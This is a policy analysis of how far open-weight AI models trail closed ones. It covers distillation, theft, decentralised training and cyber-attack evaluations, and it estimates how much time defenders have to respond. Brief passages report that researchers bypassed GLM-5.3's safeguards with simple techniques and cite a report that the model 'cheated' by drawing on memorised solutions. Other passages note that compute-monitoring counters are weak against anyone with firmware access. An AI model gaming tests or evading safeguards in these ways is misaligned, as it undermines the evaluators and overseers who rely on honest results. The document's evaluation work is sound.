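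An individual could run a model equivalent to a frontier one years before they could afford to train it. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and hardware price-performance improves by 26% a year, the cost of training a $100 million model takes 5.7 years to fall to $1,000. The same person could download an equivalent model within months and rent the chips to run it for a weekend for $1,000.

The running lag is also less stable than the training lag, because it depends on decisions by a handful of companies. If Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the few others near the frontier stopped publishing their models, people could still run the ones they had already downloaded, but the lag would grow by a day every day until another developer could afford to train a comparable model and chose to release it.

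## Checking for routes that shorten the lag

The training-lag formula gives the wait for a developer who starts from nothing and pays for the whole training run. Most people who want a capability can instead download a model, train on a stronger model's answers, improve an existing model or pool their chips with other people's. They will usually take the quickest route open to them, so an estimate based on training cost alone is an upper limit on the wait.

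It is a safe upper limit only if r, the factor by which costs fall each year, is right for the budget. Costs seem to fall more slowly for small budgets, so for someone with $1,000, an r of 2.5 gives a safer upper limit than an r of 4.2.

An analyst should then check at least seven routes.

| Route | Lag it shortens | Compute still needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release by a well-funded developer | Running | Enough to run the model | Strong, with many examples |
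| Distillation | Training | A base model, plus training on the answers | Strong that it happens, weak on how much it explains |
| Further training of an existing base | Training | From a few dollars to millions | Strong, though mostly from developers' own tests |
| Theft of parameters | Running, for the thief | Enough to run the model | Little public evidence |
| Rented cloud compute | Training and running | The same operations, at an hourly price | Strong |
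| Training over the internet | Training, for groups | More than in one data centre | Strong at small scale, none at the frontier |
| More compute per answer | Running | More for every task | Strong that scores rise, mixed on catching up |

### What one open release does to the wait

Suppose a frontier model cost $100 million to train, and an individual has $1,000. At r = 4.2, the individual could afford to repeat the run after eight years. Now suppose that a company with $10 million matches the model after T years and publishes the parameters after a further delay of d years. The individual's wait becomes

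wait = min(8, T + d).

The cost formula gives a T of 1.6 years, but the best open developers have recently needed about two to eight months. This example therefore uses five months and assumes that the company publishes immediately. The individual's $1,000 would then rent enough chips to run a trillion-parameter model for 50 hours. The company's decision to publish cuts the wait from eight years to five months. Someone using a gaming card at home would wait about a year.

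If the company keeps its model closed, the wait depends on the next developer willing to publish. If that developer is three months behind, the individual waits eight months, but if no other developer publishes, the wait goes back to eight years. An analyst should count how many developers are close to the frontier and likely to publish, as well as timing the fastest.

Some of these developers use computing power that others pay for, which makes them easy to miss. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project that uses chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The project planned to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so the run needs roughly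 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $4.3 million in H100 time at $2.50 an hour. Governments can also provide the computing power. Simpson's *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026) describes pretraining a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model questions, keeps the good answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student learns from finished solutions, which takes much less compute than finding them by trial and error.

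AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each example was 2,000 tokens long, one pass through them took about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or $16 of rented chip time. Pretraining a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take more than 45,000 times as much compute. The method was cheap because Alibaba had already paid to develop the base model and OpenAI had paid to develop o1.

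The same researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A developer that only distils can't get far ahead of the models it learns from, so distillation is more likely to shorten the lag than to change who leads.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claim that these companies took billions of tokens from American models through millions of exchanges, breaching the American companies' terms. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and argue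 that it greatly shortened development and reduced its cost. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading for leaving out the true cost of the distilled data.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

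### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies find it valuable, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, conceded before the advisory appeared that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one developer. Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled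 by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but those two came out in August and September 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions.

The number of distilled tokens doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. That is too few to have replaced pretraining, but they could still matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use far less data and choose it more carefully.

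Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on about an eleventh of the training compute. If general progress makes training six times more efficient each year, six months of it accounts for a factor of 2.4. The remaining factor of 4.5, a little over 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale, has to come from distillation, other copying, skill and tuning to tests. Distillation would have to account for about four-fifths of that remainder to be the main reason for the saving, which is possible but would make the other three explanations minor. This rough calculation covers only one pair of models, and the sixfold rate may itself include some gains from distillation.

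A cleaner experiment would be to post-train two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and compare the results on private tests. Until someone publishes such an experiment for a large model, an analyst should estimate the lag both with and without distillation.

### Can a distilled model match the original?

The White House stated in an April 2026 memorandum that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If so, a lag measured with public tests would be shorter than the real one.

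In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) argues that this is no longer consistently true. Z.ai allegedly distilled GLM 5.1 from Claude Opus 4.6. Lebovic gave both models ten security scenarios based on flaws that Lebovic's team had found but not published, so neither developer could have tuned its model to them. GLM 5.1 did better overall. Even a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios, although its predecessors could not complete the evaluation.

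The two positions are compatible, because the memorandum is about *full* performance and Lebovic tested one kind of work. Lebovic accepts that the small Qwen is no general substitute for Opus, and that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1. GLM 5.1 is also only alleged to have learned from Opus 4.6. But a student can in principle surpass its teacher at a particular task, because its developer can discard the teacher's bad answers, combine several teachers and continue with reinforcement learning. Ten scenarios are enough to show that a distilled model isn't necessarily weaker than its teacher, so anyone worried about a specific capability should test for it directly.

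### Further training of an existing base

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026, has the same 743-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, released in June. According to KrASIA, the company attributes the whole improvement to post-training. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this post-training as more reinforcement learning and synthetic practice environments.

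| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 |

These are Z.ai's own results, but GLM-5.3 also came second and GLM-5.2 fifth in FrontierSWE, an outside ranking on difficult software projects. The gains were uneven: scores rose sixfold on one test and by 20% on another. Post-training most improves the skills the developer trains for, but it can also produce skills nobody aimed for, such as GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. An analyst who watched only for new pretraining runs would have missed these gains.

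Post-training on this scale still needs a lot of compute. Some of Z.ai's practice tasks resemble several days of a senior engineer's work and require access to computing clusters. Suppose a base model costs $10 million and post-training costs $1 million. At r = 4.2, a company with $1 million would wait 1.7 years to afford both, but could start post-training at once if someone had published the base model. An individual with $1,000 would still wait 4.8 years to afford post-training alone. This route therefore helps small companies and universities most, except where a narrow skill needs only a few thousand examples.

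Many developers can also build on the same base. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. If one company distils a skill from a closed model and publishes the result, others get that skill without contacting the original developer.

### Theft of parameters

Distillation is technically different from stealing a model, though news reports sometimes describe it as theft. A distiller has to train a student model, which may turn out worse than the teacher, whereas a thief who copies the parameters has the original model with all its abilities and needs only the hardware to run it.

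Theft can cut the running lag to zero or less, since a thief could take a model before its release. But it shortens the lag only for the thief unless the thief publishes the copy, and a government that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret. The thief also doesn't gain the staff, data and chips needed to build the next model, so the advantage fades as the frontier advances.

There is little public evidence about the theft of frontier models. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports an American directive of June 2026 that told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. The directive shows official concern but does not estimate how likely theft is. A leak in 2023 shows how quickly a restricted model can spread. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone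 posted the parameters publicly about a week later. Theft is best treated as a separate scenario with a running lag of zero, because averaging it into the ordinary estimate would hide it.

### Rented cloud compute

Renting removes the cost of buying chips and lets a customer use many at once, though a model still needs the same number of operations. Using up $1 million of rented H100 time would take almost six years on eight chips but 17 days on a thousand. The training lags above already assume rental, but an analyst who starts from the price of buying a cluster should expect to shorten the estimate.

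Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world total at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, which probably leaves more than 7.8 million for everyone else. A GPT-4-scale training run, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost about $35 million and occupy about 19,000 H100s for a month, or about a quarter of one per cent of that remainder. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month.

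Much of this capacity is already under contract or busy serving users, so most developers are short of money and willing suppliers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, but these national totals can also mislead because a chip's location doesn't determine who rents it.

### Training over distant machines

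*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two kinds of distributed training. In the first, a large company links several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates this with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. This kind would help the frontier advance and so lengthen everyone else's training lag. In the second, many small owners pool their chips over the internet, which could shorten the lag.

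Slow connections are the main technical difficulty. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every batch of data. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, and at that speed the exchanges for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each participant train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing a compressed summary of the changes. This makes training somewhat less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times the compute of a centralised one.

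*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind. Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, still the largest known training run in mid-2026, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a thousand times as much. Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released more than two and a half years earlier. Each participant was expected to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few individuals own.

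Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, came closer to using ordinary hardware. They trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. The system kept running while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and it was 63% as efficient as a centralised one. But the run used only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/19,000 of Grok 4's total. Renting that much computation would have cost about $45,000.

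In the lag formula, such a group can count as one developer with a combined budget. A thousand people with $1,000 each have $1 million, which at 63% efficiency buys as much as $630,000 spent in one data centre. At r = 4.2 they could match a $100 million model after 3.5 years, compared with eight for each person alone. They might not be able to download the finished model, because Agora gives each machine only one part of it and no participant holds all the parameters.

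Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs distributed over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because pooled projects would have to attract enormous amounts of hardware. A network as fast as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Matching today's frontier would take investment closer to the $30 billion of equipment used for Bitcoin.

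However, the largest run is not always the right comparison. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. That limit is about 200 times Covenant-72B's total, rather than a thousand times. One commenter points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement.

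### Spending more compute on each answer

A user can often get better results from the same model by letting it work longer, make several attempts or use better tools. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry report, gives an example in which GLM-5.1's score on 100 programming problems rose from 52.5% to 65.5% when testers improved its tools, the information it received and the feedback on its attempts, without changing its parameters. A published score therefore underestimates what a determined user can do with a model, and the running lag for that user is shorter than the lag measured from leaderboard scores.

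Extra time also helps the leaders. In one timed test, raising the time from two hours to six let GLM-5.3 complete 24% more tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 5 complete 36% more, which widened Mythos 5's lead. So more running compute may help an open model reach a fixed level of ability without bringing it closer to the frontier.

A large project can require more compute than individuals can afford. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company Prime Intellect used more than 2,000 agents to rewrite a program in two weeks, consuming over 200 billion GLM-5.3 tokens. At Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that many tokens would cost between $400,000 and $2 million, depending on the mix of input and output.

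That barrier falls faster than the cost of training. According to PyTorchKR, the cost of running a model to reach a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or nearly 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $100,000 of running compute would fit a $1,000 budget in 1.8 years. A training run that costs 100 times the budget would take 3.2 years to fit it at r = 4.2.

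## Measuring the lag for a dangerous capability, with cyber attacks as the test

An index of general ability averages many skills, but a government preparing for one kind of harm needs to know the lag for that harm, which can differ from the overall lag by months. In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Officials who relied on the overall lag would have expected an open-weight model to reach that level of cyber skill two months later than it did.

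An average across subjects can also hide a sudden jump in one of them. Suppose a new model gains 400 points in cyber on CAISI's scale, a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, and nothing in four other subjects. The simple average of the five rises by only 80 points, equivalent to a 1.6-fold increase in the odds, which looks like an ordinary update.

### What a cyber test has to control

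A cyber attack takes several skills, and each can have its own lag. An attacker has to find a weakness in software (a vulnerability), write code that takes advantage of it (an exploit), and often move between machines on a network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the first two skills and mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate its most advanced cyber model. Recognising a known weakness is easier than finding a new one in a large program. Still, if the claim is right, open models were much closer to the frontier at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

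The test must also be hard enough to separate the models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of known vulnerabilities. That was higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that test alone, the lag would be zero. But Epoch AI considers CyberGym close to saturated, partly because some task descriptions are too vague for any model to succeed reliably.

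Each model must also be tested with the same computing budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by the group Lyptus Research, measures ability by how long a task would take a human expert. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert about 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, or 1.8 doublings. Cyber ability had recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens had about the same effect as ten months of progress. The open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the frontier, so a larger budget for just one side could have changed the measured lag completely.

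Finally, closed models often refuse to help with attacks, so testing them with their safeguards on understates their ability and makes the lag look too short. American and British government testers therefore switch those safeguards off.

### The British study of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023. Its first public measurement of the lag was *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each was a candidate for the best open-weight cyber model when it was released.

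The first part used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing finished programs, attacking websites or breaking ciphers. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

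GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best cyber models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI had put V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, so the cyber lag was again shorter.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the February models at all four difficulty levels. The evidence is weak at the hardest level, where one extra solved task raises the score by 12.5 percentage points. The overall comparison is more reliable, because AISI matched the open models with the same closed ones when it used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

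The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, starting with access to the network.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. AISI gives these results less weight than those from the narrow tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan.

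AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months based on the two parts together. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

Open models were also cheaper to use. The next table uses the developers' advertised prices.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token network run | Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 |
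| One 100-million-token network run | Opus 4.5, about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 |

For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could do about 70 runs with V4 Pro. More attempts help if failure is partly due to chance, but not if the model always stalls at the same step. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

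AISI lists several limits. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated them. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model might do worse against a well-protected company. The most important limit for forecasting is that the study can't show how long open models would take to match the much larger advances that two closed models made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the models of February.

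### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier models at writing exploits. To measure the advance, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was about three months ahead.

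Some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because they used either an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was roughly as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. An analyst measuring the lag therefore has to record which version of a model each tester used.

A jump like this makes forecasts from the trend unreliable. If the frontier had progressed at its usual rate, it would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would then reach that level between March and June 2027. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the earliest forecast would be November 2026.

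The next strong open model at first seemed to fit that slow schedule. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

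The testers also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in one component of the Chrome browser and scores how close the model gets to running code it chooses. Kimi K3 never reached that final step, while the best models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was based only on ExploitBench, so that rating is less certain than those of the other models.

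### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the parameters until 28 August for extra safety work. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and reports that the ability developed faster than the company expected. But according to Axios, Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

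The table compares results on ExploitBench as a share of the maximum score.

| Model | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | UK and US institutes | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | UK and US institutes | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 61% |

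CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is the highest partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. All three testers agree that GLM-5.3 was far ahead of earlier open models. Six weeks after Kimi K3's release, the best open-weight score had risen by at least 20 percentage points, so a cyber lag measured in July was out of date by September.

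日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the Japanese test at first put GLM-5.3 well below GLM-5.2, with 0.61 points out of 16 against 2.80. The testers read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that control how the software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it passes earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, and GLM-5.2 rose to 3.37. The institute doesn't know which of the three changes mattered most.

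The first score alone would have suggested that the newest open model was worse than its predecessor. Analysts therefore need to check the logs before using a surprisingly low score to estimate a lag. The Japanese institute also warns that users can freely change an open model's tools and instructions, so a model may still have an ability that a test in one set-up failed to find.

Slow testing also left published findings out of date. On 2 October the same institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for five weeks. The institute published its results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October, nine weeks after anyone could download the model. A government that waited for those results would have lost two months of its response time.

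### When did Mythos-like models arrive?

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company had expected other models to gain Mythos Preview's abilities eventually, and that such models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

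Epoch AI's estimate seems to contradict this. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. That long before the release of GLM-5.3's parameters was late January or February, when no one outside Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview yet.

But Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October. In its newsletter of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart compare "today's best open-weight model" with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Epoch AI published the estimate on 16 October, and 6 to 7 months before that is mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes the release of Mythos Preview. The time since 7 April depends on the end date:

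| End date | Event | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's parameters | 4.7 months |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its comparison | 5.7 months |
| 16 October | Epoch AI publishes its estimate | 6.3 months |

The other results also support this reading. GLM-5.2 had already matched the closed models of February on AISI's narrow tasks and in CAISI's assessment. If GLM-5.3 were also only at the February level, it would be no better than GLM-5.2, yet it more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation scores. This isn't proof, because Epoch AI's index uses a different mix of tests, but it makes the February reading unlikely.

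Subtracting the seven weeks between GLM-5.3's release and Epoch AI's publication leaves a lag at release of about 4.4 to 5.4 months. That is close to the 4.7 months since Mythos Preview and to the roughly four months that AsiaOne attributes to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. It is also close to the four-month average lag in general ability that Edwards and Emberson (2026) found for early 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The difference between the headline figures, 6 to 7 months for cyber and four months for general ability, therefore doesn't show that open models are further behind on cyber.

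The lag for a dangerous capability should be measured from the day people outside the company first learned of it. The method for general ability starts from the first publicly available closed model, which would exclude Mythos Preview because only selected partners could use it. The later starting date would make the lag look shorter, even though defenders already had reason to act in April.

### Long attacks still lag further behind

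Anthropic's conclusion is best supported for writing exploits. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required many dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. Even if it had completed those three on every attempt, its average success rate would be 23%. Epoch AI lists average rates on Irregular's test of 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its June successor, Mythos 5. So if the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on long attacks.

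By October the frontier had also advanced. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, though the scenarios were not identical. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular first saw the kind of progress GLM-5.3 made in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Measured from that release, the lag on long attacks is more than eight months.

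AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which trailed by four months on narrow tasks and almost seven months on the simulated network. A single figure for the cyber lag omits this difference, which matters to defenders. An attacker who can plan a campaign and needs help only with exploits can benefit from an open model months before a novice who needs the model to do everything.

### Tests and real attacks

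Good scores on these tests can exaggerate what a model could do to a real target. ExploitBench runs one browser component without the other protections of a complete browser. Its vulnerabilities are public, so a model may have seen solutions during training. Irregular found this problem in a separate test, for which it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code. GLM-5.3 drew on memorised code in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so memorisation may affect the absolute scores more than the lag.

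Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that users had not yet received to produce working attacks on six releases of a widely used browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled experiment, but it used real software, which weakens the objection that these abilities exist only in artificial tests.

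Safeguards are unlikely to add much to the lag. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques, and Irregular encountered no refusals in its tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model, so it has an interest in showing that its rival was careless. Irregular's finding is useful support because it comes from another organisation.

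### Biology and other hazards

None of these results gives a lag for biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about any capability other than cyber. There is good reason to expect the biological lag to differ. A computer can check within minutes whether an exploit works, so a developer can let a model practise thousands of times and reward each success. Laboratory work is slow to check and requires materials and manual skill that a language model can't supply, so the biological lag could be longer. But it could be shorter if the dangerous part is expert advice, because open models may already have learned much of that from the same scientific literature as closed ones.

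To find out, researchers would have to compare open and closed models directly on biological tasks, with safeguards off and equal budgets, as AISI did for cyber. The most realistic test would compare what novices achieve in a laboratory with each model's help. Such a trial can take months to organise and run, so if the biological lag were as short as the cyber lag, newer open models could overtake those in the trial before the results came out.

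## Working out how much time the lag leaves for action

The window for protective work is what remains of a lag once someone has noticed the capability and decided on a response:

window = lag − time to notice − time to decide

Suppose open-weight models take five months to match a new closed model at cyber attacks, within the four to seven months that AISI found. If officials need one month to learn of the capability and another to agree on a response, they have three months left to act. If learning of it takes three months and agreeing takes two, they have no time left.

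The time to notice depends on when the lag starts. The 4.7-month lag between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 starts on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the time to notice is zero for anyone who read the announcement. An analyst who measures the lag from the end of training must subtract the weeks when only the developer knew about the model.

Planning with a range of lags is safer than planning with an average. If the lag is equally likely to be anything from four to seven months, and noticing and deciding take two months, the time left to act is between two and five months, with an average of three and a half. A measure that takes three months fits within the average but would finish late one time in three.

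### Which measures fit

A measure that takes longer than the window has to start before the window opens. If it takes m months and the lag is five months, the latest safe start is m − 5 months before the capability appears. The table assumes a five-month lag and a three-month window.

| Measure | Time needed | Fits in the window? | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and installing a software patch | About 2 months | Yes | 3 months after the capability appears |
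| Giving a maintainer the usual 90 days to fix a flaw | 3 months | Only if someone finds the flaw on the first day | 2 months after |
| Launching a defensive tool | 1–6 months | Sometimes | From 4 months after to 1 month before |
| Passing a major new law | About 3¼ years | No | Almost 3 years before |
| Building controls into chips | 5½–8 years | No | 5–7½ years before |

The patching figure combines the time to write a fix and the time to install it. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a severe flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives a median of 43 days for an organisation to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier.

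The range for defensive tools comes from two Anthropic tools. Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests fixes, came out less than a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A scanner for open-source projects took six months. The legal example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024. A US president can issue an executive order much faster, but a successor can cancel it just as quickly. President Biden's October 2023 order, which required developers to report very large training runs, lasted until January 2025.

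Chip-based controls could count the operations a chip performs or stop it from working without a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls. The new chips would then take another four years to become common enough to matter. No running lag measured so far is nearly that long. The training lag for someone with $1,000 might be long enough, at eight years or more, but that person would download a model instead of training one. Chip controls therefore make sense for overseeing the large training runs of the 2030s, but they can't contain a capability that already exists.

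Some oversight of compute is much quicker. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and network layouts to bill their customers. Ansari reports that software using such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 also has built-in counters for operations. Adapting them would be the cheapest form of metering but also the weakest, because they were designed for debugging and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them.

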